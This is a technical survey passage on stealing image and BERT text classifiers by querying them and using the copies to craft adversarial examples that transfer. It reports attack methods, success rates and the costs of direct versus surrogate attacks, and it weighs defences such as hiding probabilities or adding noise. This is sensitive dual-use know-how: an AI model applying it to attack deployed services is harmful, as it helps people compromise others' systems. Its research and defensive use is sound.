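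It is reasonable to assume that an attacker can learn the victim's architecture. Rakin and colleagues cite several earlier side-channel attacks that recovered architectures with very high accuracy. For small networks, an attacker may need only the victim's outputs, as in Liu and colleagues' attack.

Rakin and colleagues trained each surrogate on about 8% of the public training data (4,096 labelled images for CIFAR-10). The table gives the victim's accuracy on adversarial examples made with the surrogate, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

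| Victim | Clean accuracy | Architecture only: fidelity | Architecture only: accuracy under attack | With partial weights: fidelity | With partial weights: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.16% | 73.59% | 62.58% | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.11% | 73.24% | 63.53% | 89.22% | 1.69% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 71.52% | 62.08% | 86.55% | 17.2% |
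| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 69.7% | 33.97% | 42.7% | 64.11% | 6.61% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.05% | 98.01% | 68.28% | 98.77% | 43.5% |

When the attacker knew only the architecture, the attack was weak on all five victims. The CIFAR-10 victims still classified more than 60% of the adversarial images correctly. When the attacker also knew part of the weights, the attack on both CIFAR-10 ResNets was almost as strong as a white-box attack, which reduced their accuracy to zero. Each weight had eight bits, and knowing only the most significant bit of about 90% of the weights, or roughly 12% of all the bits, was enough to reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to 2.21%.

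On the CIFAR victims, fidelity and attack strength rose together, so those results don't show whether higher fidelity caused the stronger attacks. On the traffic-sign victim, a surrogate built knowing only the architecture already agreed with the victim on 98% of test images. Adding partial weights raised fidelity by less than a point but cut the victim's accuracy under attack by a further 25 points. So even a surrogate with the victim's exact architecture and 98% fidelity can produce much weaker attacks than one that also has some of the victim's weights.

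Rakin and colleagues' ResNet-34 result also differs sharply from Jindal and colleagues' in *Army of Thieves*. Both experiments used a ResNet-34 victim and surrogate on CIFAR-10, with fidelity of 73–75%. Adversarial examples from Rakin and colleagues' surrogate reduced the victim's accuracy to 63.5%, while those from Jindal and colleagues' surrogate reduced it to 0.6%. The attack settings may have differed, and the surrogates were trained differently. Jindal and colleagues' surrogate started from ImageNet weights and was trained on 27,000 of the victim's labels, whereas Rakin and colleagues' was trained on 4,096 labelled images and none of the victim's outputs.

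Adversarial examples from a surrogate in another family can transfer better than those from a poorly trained surrogate with the victim's architecture. Rakin and colleagues compare their attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with one that uses an Inception-V1 surrogate, a different kind of convolutional network. The examples from Inception-V1 reduced the victim's accuracy to 20.5%, while those from the matching surrogate with no leaked weights reduced it only to 62.6%. The Inception-V1 surrogate had presumably trained on much more data, in which case training quality mattered more than matching the architecture.

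### When the victim's architecture is unknown

An attacker who can't learn the victim's architecture might look for a surrogate architecture that works against most victims. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested several candidates against four commercial vision services in 2022. It trained its surrogates on public images rather than the services' answers, so they weren't stolen copies. It tried 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces by gender.

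They compared ResNet, VGG and Inception surrogates and found that no architecture was best across attacks. This contradicts an earlier laboratory result, in which examples made on VGG networks transferred widely but those made on other networks almost never worked outside their own family. The new finding doesn't show that matching is useless, because the services' architectures were secret and the experimenters couldn't tell which surrogates, if any, matched them. It is also based on a chart of averages over the four services, without the regression analysis that the study applied to most other factors.

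The regressions did cover the depth of ResNet surrogates. In object recognition, differences between the services accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the choice of attack accounted for another 24 percentage points. Pretraining and changes to the training data added 1 point, and depth added practically nothing. On the gender task, attacks made with the deepest ResNet transferred about 2 percentage points less often than those made with the shallowest.

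Among the VGG surrogates, examples made with VGG-16 caused 7.8 points more misclassification than those made with VGG-11, but VGG-13 and VGG-19 did almost exactly as well as VGG-11. The study concludes that an intermediate depth is best. This particular VGG-16 may instead have happened to be a good surrogate, since an effect of depth would probably show up at neighbouring depths too.

The study also found that pretraining doesn't always help when the victim's base is unknown. In object recognition, ImageNet pretraining made the surrogates about 5 points more accurate, but the services misclassified their adversarial examples 1.8 points less often. It also made the services 2 points more likely to return the same wrong label as the surrogate. On the gender task, pretraining improved transfer by 1 to 2 points. Any benefit from general knowledge of photographs seems small here compared with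 the gains Chen and colleagues found from using the right base, although they measured fidelity rather than transfer.

Some of the transfer to these services may not have depended on the surrogate's gradients. The experimenters also generated random patterns that changed every pixel value by 0.1, redrawing each one up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. These patterns caused misclassification rates of 17% to 39% on the four services, compared with average rates of 6% to 23% for the ResNet surrogates across all the standard attacks. If nearly random changes work this well, the choice of surrogate architecture can't make much difference to that part of the transfer.

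Guessing the victim's architecture wrong might hurt an attacker more when the victim is a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information across all of them, so they process images differently from convolutional networks. Jindal and colleagues left them out for lack of computing power. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, whose surrogates were built without querying the victim, an iterated attack using a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled a Swin transformer less than half as often as it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network. The difference in design is a plausible reason, but the Swin may also be harder to fool in general. Separating the two explanations would require attacking both victims with a transformer surrogate as well.

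How a surrogate is trained can matter more than whether its architecture matches the victim's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained Swin transformer transferred far better to undefended victims than those made on an ordinary ResNet-50. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture may therefore gain more from changing the surrogate's training than from guessing the architecture.

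## Surrogates trained to attack rather than to copy

An attacker who wants adversarial examples doesn't need the surrogate that agrees with the victim most often. Several researchers have trained surrogates purely to make attacks transfer, sometimes accepting lower accuracy. They mostly trained them on the same kind of data as the victim, with the dataset's own labels, and never queried the victim. Their results show which properties help an attack, but not how much a stolen surrogate would gain from the same training.

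### Smooth and jagged loss surfaces

The first-order account of transfer treats the gradient as constant over the whole perturbation. A better approximation includes the curvature of the loss. If $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by about

$$\delta^\top \nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The largest eigenvalue of $H$, written $\sigma(H)$, is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define a model's smoothness as the average of this eigenvalue over the data:

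$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\sigma(\nabla_x^2 L(x,y))\big]$$

A smaller value means a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient some distance from the original image is still similar to the gradient at the image itself. On a jagged surrogate, the gradient soon changes direction, and an iterated attack may climb a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss that the victim's loss doesn't have in the same place.

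Suppose the surrogate's loss has two well-separated peaks within the attacker's budget. One is 10 high and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 0.1 on either side, and the other is 6 high and falls linearly to zero at a distance of 1. The victim's loss has the same two peaks, both shifted by 0.2. An attack that maximises the surrogate's loss goes to the top of its taller peak, where the victim's loss is zero. At the top of the surrogate's broad peak, the victim's loss would be 4.8. Removing the narrow peak from the surrogate would therefore make the attack transfer better, even though the surrogate would match the victim less closely.

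Once the copy is close enough that the shift is below about 0.043, the narrow peak becomes the better choice. Smoothness helps because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the victim's peaks are, so it should matter less as the copy improves. This fits the results of Jagielski and colleagues, who got 100% transfer from near-exact copies without smoothing.

In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that real networks behave like this. They plotted the losses of surrogates and victims on the plane through an original image and two adversarial examples, averaging over 500 images. An ordinary surrogate's loss had sharp peaks. The loss of a set of surrogates built for attack was much smoother and had nearly the same shape as that of a victim with the same architecture, slightly shifted. They add that flatness helps only up to a point, since a completely flat loss would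 give the attacker no gradient to follow.

### A little robustness

Adversarial training tends to produce a better surrogate than ordinary training when the perturbations are small, and a worse one when they are large. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss, so training against such perturbations penalises curvature. In their measurements, as the perturbation size used in training grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, alignment with ordinary victims kept falling, and transfer rose and then fell.

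They suspect that alignment falls because adversarial training adds images unlike the victim's training data. To test this more generally, they trained surrogates with four common ways of altering the data. Cutout masks part of an image, mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, and label smoothing moves some probability from the true class to all the others equally. On CIFAR-10, all four reduced alignment, and the three that change labels reduced it most. The strongest CutMix setting cut transfer to a VGG-16 victim from 42.3% to 10.8% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The strong augmentations also left the smallest gap between training and test performance, so techniques a thief might use to improve a copy can make it a much worse surrogate for attack.

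Label smoothing reduced a ResNet-18 surrogate's alignment with an ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047. Smoothed labels are soft, but they give every wrong class the same probability, whereas a victim's probabilities show which wrong class scored highest. The benefit that Juuti and colleagues found from using probabilities therefore probably came from the information in the victim's outputs rather than from softness itself.

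Some training methods improve smoothness without altering the data. Input gradient regularisation adds the length of the input gradient to the training loss, and Jacobian regularisation does the same with the gradients of the logits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises the weights so that the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. The table shows results for ResNet-18 surrogates attacking a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using untargeted PGD with a budget of 4/255. The alignment and transfer figures come from separate tests, so the pairing is approximate.

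| Surrogate training | Gradient alignment | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% |
| Light adversarial training | 0.139 | 50.3% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 0.139 | 55.6% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 0.185 | 65.8% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 0.219 | 70.1% |

Light adversarial training and input gradient regularisation barely changed alignment but raised transfer by 8 and 13 points respectively, as expected if smoothness itself helps. SAM surrogates were less smooth than those trained with input gradient regularisation but better aligned, and they transferred more often here. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, input gradient regularisation usually beat SAM. The smoothest surrogate isn't always the best, which complicates the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother surrogates transfer better.

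How much the surrogate's smoothness matters also depends on the size of the perturbation. Against a DenseNet-121, the surrogate with input gradient regularisation did worse than the ordinary one at 4/255 (63.7% against 70.7%) but better at 8/255 (96.9% against 93.0%). The attacker mainly needs the right direction for a short step, but a longer step also requires a surrogate smooth enough for that direction to remain useful.

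Zhang and colleagues measured how alignment, smoothness and the surrogate's accuracy correlated with transfer for four victims and three budgets on each of the two datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for alignment, from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness, and from −0.26 to 0.29 for accuracy. A linear regression on alignment and smoothness explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in transfer. Adding accuracy and the attack's success on the surrogate itself raised that by at most 5 percentage points.

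These figures show that transfer varies a good deal even among surrogates that would all look competent in an ordinary test. They don't show that accuracy is irrelevant. The experimenters deliberately kept accuracy high, with all the regularised CIFAR-10 surrogates between 90% and 95%, so it varied too little to explain much of the difference in transfer. The regressions also left out fidelity.

The advantage also held on three commercial image services, where a surrogate trained with SAM and input gradient regularisation raised untargeted success by 10, 15 and 41 percentage points over an ordinary surrogate, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Light adversarial training worked better than heavy adversarial training on all three. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* had found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer to such services, possibly because it didn't separate light training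 from heavy.

### Stopping training early

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* adds a penalty or changes the training data, while *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* reports large gains from simply stopping training sooner. In its experiments, surrogates of five architectures trained on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, with versions saved along the way. Attacks on fully trained victims could then change each pixel value by at most 0.05. Iterated FGSM on a fully trained ResNet-18 surrogate reduced the accuracy of five victims to 22–35%. The best undertrained version reduced it to 2–6%, even though undertrained models are by definition worse at the original task.

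Curvature is a better explanation than alignment for why attacks made on the final versions of the surrogates transferred less well. Alignment rose sharply after epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped, and in many cases it barely fell later, so it can't explain the decline. Curvature reached a local minimum at the epoch with the best transfer for every architecture except MobileNetV2, for which undertraining helped least. Momentum, which helps an attack escape small peaks, also gave a larger advantage on surrogates with more curvature. A regression on alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the victims' accuracy under attack.

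The experimenters picked the best version of each surrogate after seeing how well each one transferred, which makes the method look better than it otherwise would. But for every attack except one, the same version of each surrogate was best against all the victims, so an attacker could find that version by testing on other models they had trained themselves. The gains were less consistent on ImageNet. An undertrained DenseNet-121 reduced a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to 5.3%, versus 17.1% for the fully trained version, but undertraining gave a MobileNetV2 surrogate no consistent advantage.

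### Attacking many sets of weights

An attacker can also use many surrogates so that the attack depends less on the quirks of any one. Training them separately takes a lot of computation, so Gubri and colleagues obtain them from one trained network. Their method, LGV (short for "large geometric vicinity"), trains the network for another 5 to 10 epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saves its weights four times per epoch. The attack then uses a different saved network at each step, so it takes about as much computation as attacking one network.

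The test used a ResNet-50 surrogate, an iterated $L_\infty$ attack and 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight victims classified correctly. The table gives the transfer rates for six of the victims.

| Victim | Ordinary surrogate | LGV |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (same design) | 45.3% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6% | 85.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5% | 69.3% |
| VGG-19 | 16.6% | 67.8% |
| Inception v1 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
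| Inception v3 | 5.3% | 25.3% |

The victim that shared the surrogate's architecture was still the easiest to fool, but LGV's gains didn't depend on that match. LGV added about 50 points against ResNet-50 and almost as much or more against every other victim except Inception v3. With LGV, the ResNet-50 surrogate fooled a VGG-19 more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate fooled another ResNet-50, although the two victims may differ in how easy they are to fool.

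Flatness seems to account for only part of the gain. Attacks built on the average of the saved weights, used as a single network, fooled the matching victim 84.9% of the time. This averaged network was much flatter than the original, as measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights (30 against 558). But the individual saved networks were also flatter than the original, and attacks built on them transferred less well. The directions in which the saved weights vary also matter. Gubri and colleagues took these variations from one network and added them to the averaged weights of another, trained independently. Attacks built this way transferred 3 to 12 points better than those built by adding random variations, so separately trained networks share some useful directions.

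The same researchers had earlier given a statistical reason for attacking many networks. In Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training data $D$ but not the random choices made in training. The victim's weights $\theta$ are then like a random draw from a posterior distribution, which says how probable each set of weights is given the data. The best perturbation is the one that most reduces the true label's average probability over this distribution:

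$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\big]$$

Training in cycles approximates the distribution. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the network to a new region of weights. It then lowers the rate, adds a little noise and saves several sets of weights.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet, this raised $L_\infty$ transfer to a ResNet-50 victim from 47.8% to 78.7%. It also added 18 to 38 points against four other architectures, so again the gain wasn't limited to victims that matched the surrogate's architecture. An ensemble of separately trained networks needed four to six members to do as well against an ImageNet victim of the same architecture, which took 2.5 to 3.5 times as much training computation.

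The method doesn't always beat a larger ensemble. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacker used surrogates of four architectures against a VGG-19. Sampling weights gave 45.2% transfer, compared with 45.6% for one ordinary network per architecture. Four ordinary networks per architecture reached 59.1% but required four times as much training.

More surrogates don't make up for poor training either. Zhang and colleagues compared LGV with their own surrogates in targeted attacks on a DenseNet-121, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 4/255. The attacks succeeded 36.4% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 53.4% with LGV, and 64.5% with a single surrogate trained with SAM and Jacobian regularisation. Applying LGV's extra training in the ordinary way to a SAM surrogate reduced transfer from 55.8% to 51.3%. They tentatively suggest that SAM works so well because a single SAM network behaves somewhat like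 an average of many networks.

### Applying this to stolen surrogates

An attacker could apply any of these methods to answers already collected from the victim, so they needn't require extra queries. In the Bayesian framework, the victim's answers are further data about its weights, and they narrow the distribution by ruling out many networks that would fit the training set equally well. Averaging over many networks should therefore help most when the attacker has few answers or only hard labels, and least when the copy is nearly exact. Jindal and colleagues' five surrogates of one ResNet could form such an ensemble, with the added advantage that their architectures differ.

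Juuti and colleagues' gain from dropout and better training settings suggests that how an attacker trains on stolen answers matters. Attackers usually keep the version of the surrogate with the highest agreement, but the undertraining results suggest that an earlier version might be better for attack.

But the gains may be smaller for a stolen surrogate. The ordinary surrogates in these experiments were trained without any information about the particular victim, which left a lot of room for improvement. A stolen surrogate may already be well aligned with the victim, and heavy smoothing could erase some of what it learned from it. Extraction queries also often use different kinds of images from those the victim was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing the training data harms alignment. Their result may not apply to extraction, because the victim labels the queries, whereas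 mixup and label smoothing impose labels that an ordinary victim was never trained on.

None of the four papers directly tests whether training a surrogate for attack adds to the benefit of training it on the victim's answers or replaces that benefit. A suitable experiment would train several surrogates on one fixed set of the victim's answers, some in the ordinary way and some with SAM, early stopping or sampled weights, and then repeat the training with the dataset's own labels. It would measure fidelity, alignment, smoothness and transfer for each surrogate.

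### Adversarially trained victims

Adversarial training may make a victim easier to copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) extracted ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers. Copies of the adversarially trained victims had up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement of copies of ordinary victims, with less than three quarters of the queries. They were also more accurate on adversarial examples.

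Extraction can therefore carry over some robustness as well as accuracy, even when the attacker adds no adversarial training. A plausible reason is that adversarial training changes the victim's probabilities around ordinary images, and a surrogate that fits those probabilities learns a smoother function. Khaled and colleagues' comparison is with copies of ordinary models, so it doesn't show that a copy is as robust as its victim. A copy's robustness also doesn't show how often attacks made on it will transfer, but inheriting only a little robustness might make it a better surrogate.

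Zhang and colleagues tested which surrogates transfer best to adversarially trained victims, again without querying the victims. The next table gives untargeted results for ResNet-18 surrogates attacking two VGG-16 victims on CIFAR-10.

| Victim's training budget | Ordinary surrogate | Same adversarial training as victim | SAM and Jacobian regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.3% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
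| 0.05 | 22.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |

Copying the victim's training method helped in both cases, and much more against the victim with the larger budget, but other methods did better. Input gradient regularisation alone reached 91.2% against the first victim, and the paper reports that SAM combined with one of the two input penalties did best against every victim. If so, SAM with input gradient regularisation must have exceeded 69.6% against the second.

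However, these victims were only lightly defended. The paper defines their training budgets as $L_2$ lengths, and for comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.7. Transfer to more strongly defended models can be far lower, and was below 10% for two of Wang, Zheng and colleagues' victims.

Early stopping doesn't seem to help against robust victims. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* found no advantage for undertrained surrogates when both surrogate and victim were robust ResNet-18s. SAM looks more promising. Against an adversarially trained Inception-type network on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got 27.6% transfer from an ordinary vision transformer and 40.5% from one trained with SAM, although the SAM version was 4 points less accurate. With a stronger attack, the rates were 43.8% and 79.9%. SAM may not explain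 the whole difference, because only the ordinary transformer had large-scale pretraining and strong data augmentation.

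## Text classifiers and translation systems

An attacker can change a pixel by any amount, so a surrogate with a smooth loss gives useful directions for small steps. Text doesn't allow small steps because a sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can't submit a word halfway between "good" and "bad". There is also less evidence on text. Almost half of the 97 model-stealing papers that Oliynyk and colleagues gathered concern image classifiers.

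### Ranking words by their gradients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The rest of the network computes with these numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, $g_i$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss there, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. Making the replacement changes the loss by about

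$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^\top g_i$$

The attacker computes this value for every allowed replacement and uses it to rank them.

Suppose a film-review classifier labels "This touching film has a clever script" as positive, and the attacker's surrogate gives the same label. The surrogate's gradient is largest at "touching", so the attacker tries changing that word first. For simplicity, suppose each embedding has two numbers instead of several hundred. The embedding of "touching" is $(-1, 0.5)$, and the gradient there is $(2, -1)$.

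| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| moving | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| poignant | (−0.2, 0.6) | 1.5 |
| affecting | (0.1, 0.1) | 2.6 |
| dreadful | (1.5, −0.5) | 6.0 |

"Dreadful" has the highest score but reverses the meaning, so the attacker rules it out. The scores are also unreliable, because the gradient is accurate only for small changes and replacing a word is a large one. The attacker therefore runs the surrogate on the remaining candidates and might find that "poignant" raises the loss most and changes the label. The attacker then sends "This poignant film has a clever script" to the victim. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, use this procedure with the 50 best-scoring candidates at each position, and report that checking at least 10 was critical for strong results.

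Changes to text must preserve meaning rather than stay within a set distance. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts a changed sentence as adversarial only if it keeps the original meaning and the model misclassifies it. Researchers use automatic checks to approximate this condition, but the checks are imperfect. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, allow dictionary synonyms that are the same part of speech as the original word. One of their examples, which fooled all 63 of the news classifiers they trained, replaced "cut" with "contract" in a sentence about NASA's budget. Another changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", which few readers would accept as having the same meaning. Other researchers allow typing errors or set a minimum similarity score, so transfer rates from different papers are even harder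 to compare for text than for images.

Gradient alignment is also harder to define for text. If two models have embeddings of different dimensions, their gradients lie in different spaces and the angle between them is undefined. Transfer depends on whether a word that ranks high on the surrogate also works on the victim. An attacker whose surrogate ranks words badly can't compensate with a slightly larger $\epsilon$ and has to change more words, which alters the meaning more.

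### Copying a classifier with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, found that random words work quite well as queries for copying text models, although random noise had worked very poorly for image classifiers. Their victims were built on BERT-large, a 24-layer network pretrained on a large body of text, and the attacker started from the same public weights. The attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples, using either random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary or text taken from Wikipedia. One victim judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and another judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

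| Task and victim accuracy | Queries | Answers | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 93.1% | Random words | Probabilities | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Sentiment, 93.1% | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Sentiment, 93.1% | Wikipedia | Hard labels | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Inference, 85.8% | Random words | Probabilities | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Inference, 85.8% | Wikipedia | Probabilities | 77.8% | 82.2% |
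| Inference, 85.8% | Wikipedia | Hard labels | 77.1% | 80.9% |

Querying with random words instead of Wikipedia text lowered fidelity by only about 2 points on each task. The sentiment task has two classes, so when both models are wrong they must give the same label. This makes it possible to calculate from the sentiment figures that the surrogate copied about 70% of the victim's errors with random words and 75% with Wikipedia text, compared with 21–51% in the CIFAR-10 experiments on matching architectures. Some of that overlap may come from the public weights both models started from. Krishna and colleagues didn't report how many errors an independently trained BERT would share.

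Pretraining probably explains why nonsense queries work, because the surrogate already represents language well before the first query. In a question-answering test, switching from real queries to random words lowered F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by about 24 points for a network without such pretraining and about 12 points for BERT. Even with pretraining, random words failed completely on yes-or-no questions, and on sentiment they needed more queries. With a tenth of the usual number, random words gave a surrogate 75.9% accuracy and Wikipedia text gave 89.6%.

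Krishna and colleagues did not measure adversarial transfer, but they found that fidelity was lower on new Wikipedia and random-word queries than on the tasks' own data. This suggests that the copies are less faithful away from ordinary inputs, so they may also be less faithful on adversarial text full of odd synonyms or typing errors. The researchers also tried to find queries near the decision boundary using gradient-based word changes, with limited success. Comparable synthetic queries helped targeted attacks on images, but whether they would improve transfer for text is untested.

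### Attacks from stolen BERT classifiers

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested both extraction and transfer on four text tasks. Two victim models classified the sentiment of Trustpilot and Yelp reviews. The other two sorted AG News articles into four topics and blog posts into ten. The attacker knew none of the victims' training data, and queried the AG News model with CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other three with Amazon reviews. The victims returned probabilities, and the surrogates started from public BERT weights.

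The attack introduces typos, such as "0h" for "oh", into the tokens with the largest gradients on the surrogate. The table compares query budgets of one and five times the size of the victim's training set.

| Task | Smaller budget | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy, smaller → larger budget | Transfer, smaller → larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 22,142 | 85.5% | 85.3% → 85.8% | 48.6% → 47.3% |
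| Yelp | 520,000 | 95.6% | 94.1% → 95.0% | 35.5% → 43.3% |
| AG News | 112,000 | 94.5% | 90.5% → 92.3% | 47.5% → 53.6% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | 97.1% | 88.2% → 92.8% | 64.9% → 76.5% |

More queries improved transfer by 6 to 12 points on three tasks. They didn't help on Trustpilot, where the surrogate had already matched the victim's accuracy. Similarly, the benefit of further queries eventually levelled off in the image results. He and colleagues credit the gains to higher fidelity, but they measured only accuracy. On AG News, the accuracies at the smaller query budget are consistent with any fidelity from 85% to 96%. Comparing the tasks doesn't support a simple link between fidelity and transfer either, because the blog surrogate was furthest behind its victim in accuracy but had the highest transfer rate.

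Smaller budgets and less suitable queries made the surrogates less accurate, and the drop was sharp for blog posts. A surrogate trained on about 710 Amazon reviews was 37% accurate, and one trained on 7,098 news articles was 83% accurate instead of 88%. The paper gives no transfer rates for these surrogates, so the effect of the query source on transfer is unknown.

He et al. also report transfer for three attacks that don't use gradients, and conclude from their lower rates that extraction makes the victim more vulnerable. At the smaller budget, these attacks transferred at rates between 16% and 53%. But their rates change with the number of extraction queries, from 34.7% to 64.4% in one case, so the attacker must have made those examples on the stolen surrogates too. The comparison shows that one attack works better than three others, but it doesn't include random typing errors as a noise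 control or a surrogate trained without querying the victim.

Yuan and colleagues trained their classifiers independently, so their results give some idea of what an attacker could achieve without stealing a model. On AG News, synonym attacks made on one BERT-type model fooled another 39.6% of the time. Attacks made on the stolen surrogates did only somewhat better on the same dataset, at 47.5% and 53.6%, but the attacks differ too much for the gap to measure the benefit of extraction.

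A surrogate has a practical advantage over attacking the victim directly. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) reports that direct attacks usually need hundreds or thousands of queries per adversarial example, costing about $0.50 to $1. Copying the blog classifier would cost $7.10 by He and colleagues' estimate, which would pay for only 7 to 14 direct examples. Direct attacks also fail when queries are scarce. In tests reported in *Q-FAKER* (2025), which proposes an attack that never queries the victim, the success of direct attacks dropped to nearly zero as the limit fell from 20 queries to one.

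### Probabilities and noisy answers

He et al. repeated the smaller-budget attack with several changes to the victim's outputs. "Flattened" means the victim divides its logits by 5 before applying softmax. For example, logits of 6, 2 and 0 would normally give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, but flattening gives 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. In the noise rows, the victim adds random values to the probabilities. Each cell gives the transfer rate, with the surrogate's accuracy in brackets.

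| Victim's answers | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 48.6% (85.3%) | 35.5% (94.1%) | 47.5% (90.5%) | 64.9% (88.2%) |
| Hard labels | 40.2% (84.6%) | 21.6% (93.7%) | 33.0% (90.0%) | 51.4% (85.6%) |
| Flattened | 58.7% (85.3%) | 36.1% (94.5%) | 53.3% (90.9%) | 66.7% (86.7%) |
| Noise of 0.2 | 49.7% (85.1%) | 25.4% (93.7%) | 35.4% (90.2%) | 52.2% (85.3%) |
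| Noise of 0.5 | 28.3% (82.7%) | 16.6% (92.5%) | 20.0% (89.0%) | 32.8% (81.8%) |

Hard labels reduced transfer by 8 to 15 points, but reduced accuracy by less than a point on three tasks and by 2.6 points on the fourth. Juuti and colleagues found the same pattern on handwritten digits. Krishna and colleagues found that hard labels barely affected their copies, and concluded that hiding the probabilities is not a viable defence. That conclusion holds for theft, but hiding the probabilities does offer some protection against transfer.

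Flattening the victim's output probabilities improved transfer on every task. A confident victim assigns almost no probability to its second and third choices, and flattening makes their relative scores easier for the surrogate to learn. An owner who flattens probabilities to hide information may therefore help the attacker.

Noise of 0.2 had little effect on Trustpilot, but on the other tasks it lowered transfer almost to the hard-label rates and reduced the victims' accuracy by less than 2 points. Only noise of 0.5 brought transfer well below the hard-label rates, and it reduced the victims' accuracy to between 62% and 88%. He and colleagues conclude that the attacks remain effective unless the owner sacrifices the victim's performance. Their results also show that a useful partial defence is possible with little or no loss of accuracy, though transfer rates remain substantial.

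### When the pretrained models differ

On AG News, He and colleagues also varied the pretrained models. BERT-base is a smaller version of BERT-large, and RoBERTa and XLNet are later pretrained language models.

| Victim | Surrogate | Surrogate accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
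| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |

The first four rows compare different surrogates against the same victim. Matching the victim's architecture added 10 points of transfer against BERT-base and 17 against BERT-large. Against BERT-base, the larger surrogate was slightly more accurate but transferred less often, so capacity and architecture match have different effects, as they did on images. Krishna and colleagues tested the same four pairings on the inference task and found that BERT-large always gave the more accurate copy, whichever version the victim used. They call matching architectures a secondary concern, which seems right for accuracy but wrong for transfer.

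The matching surrogates in these experiments also shared the victim's pretrained base. RoBERTa-base has nearly the same layers as BERT-base, but different weights and a different tokenizer. Transfer to it was 11 points lower than to BERT-base, which suggests that the layers alone don't account for the benefit. RoBERTa may also be harder to fool, since Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models pretrained on more data resisted transferred attacks better.

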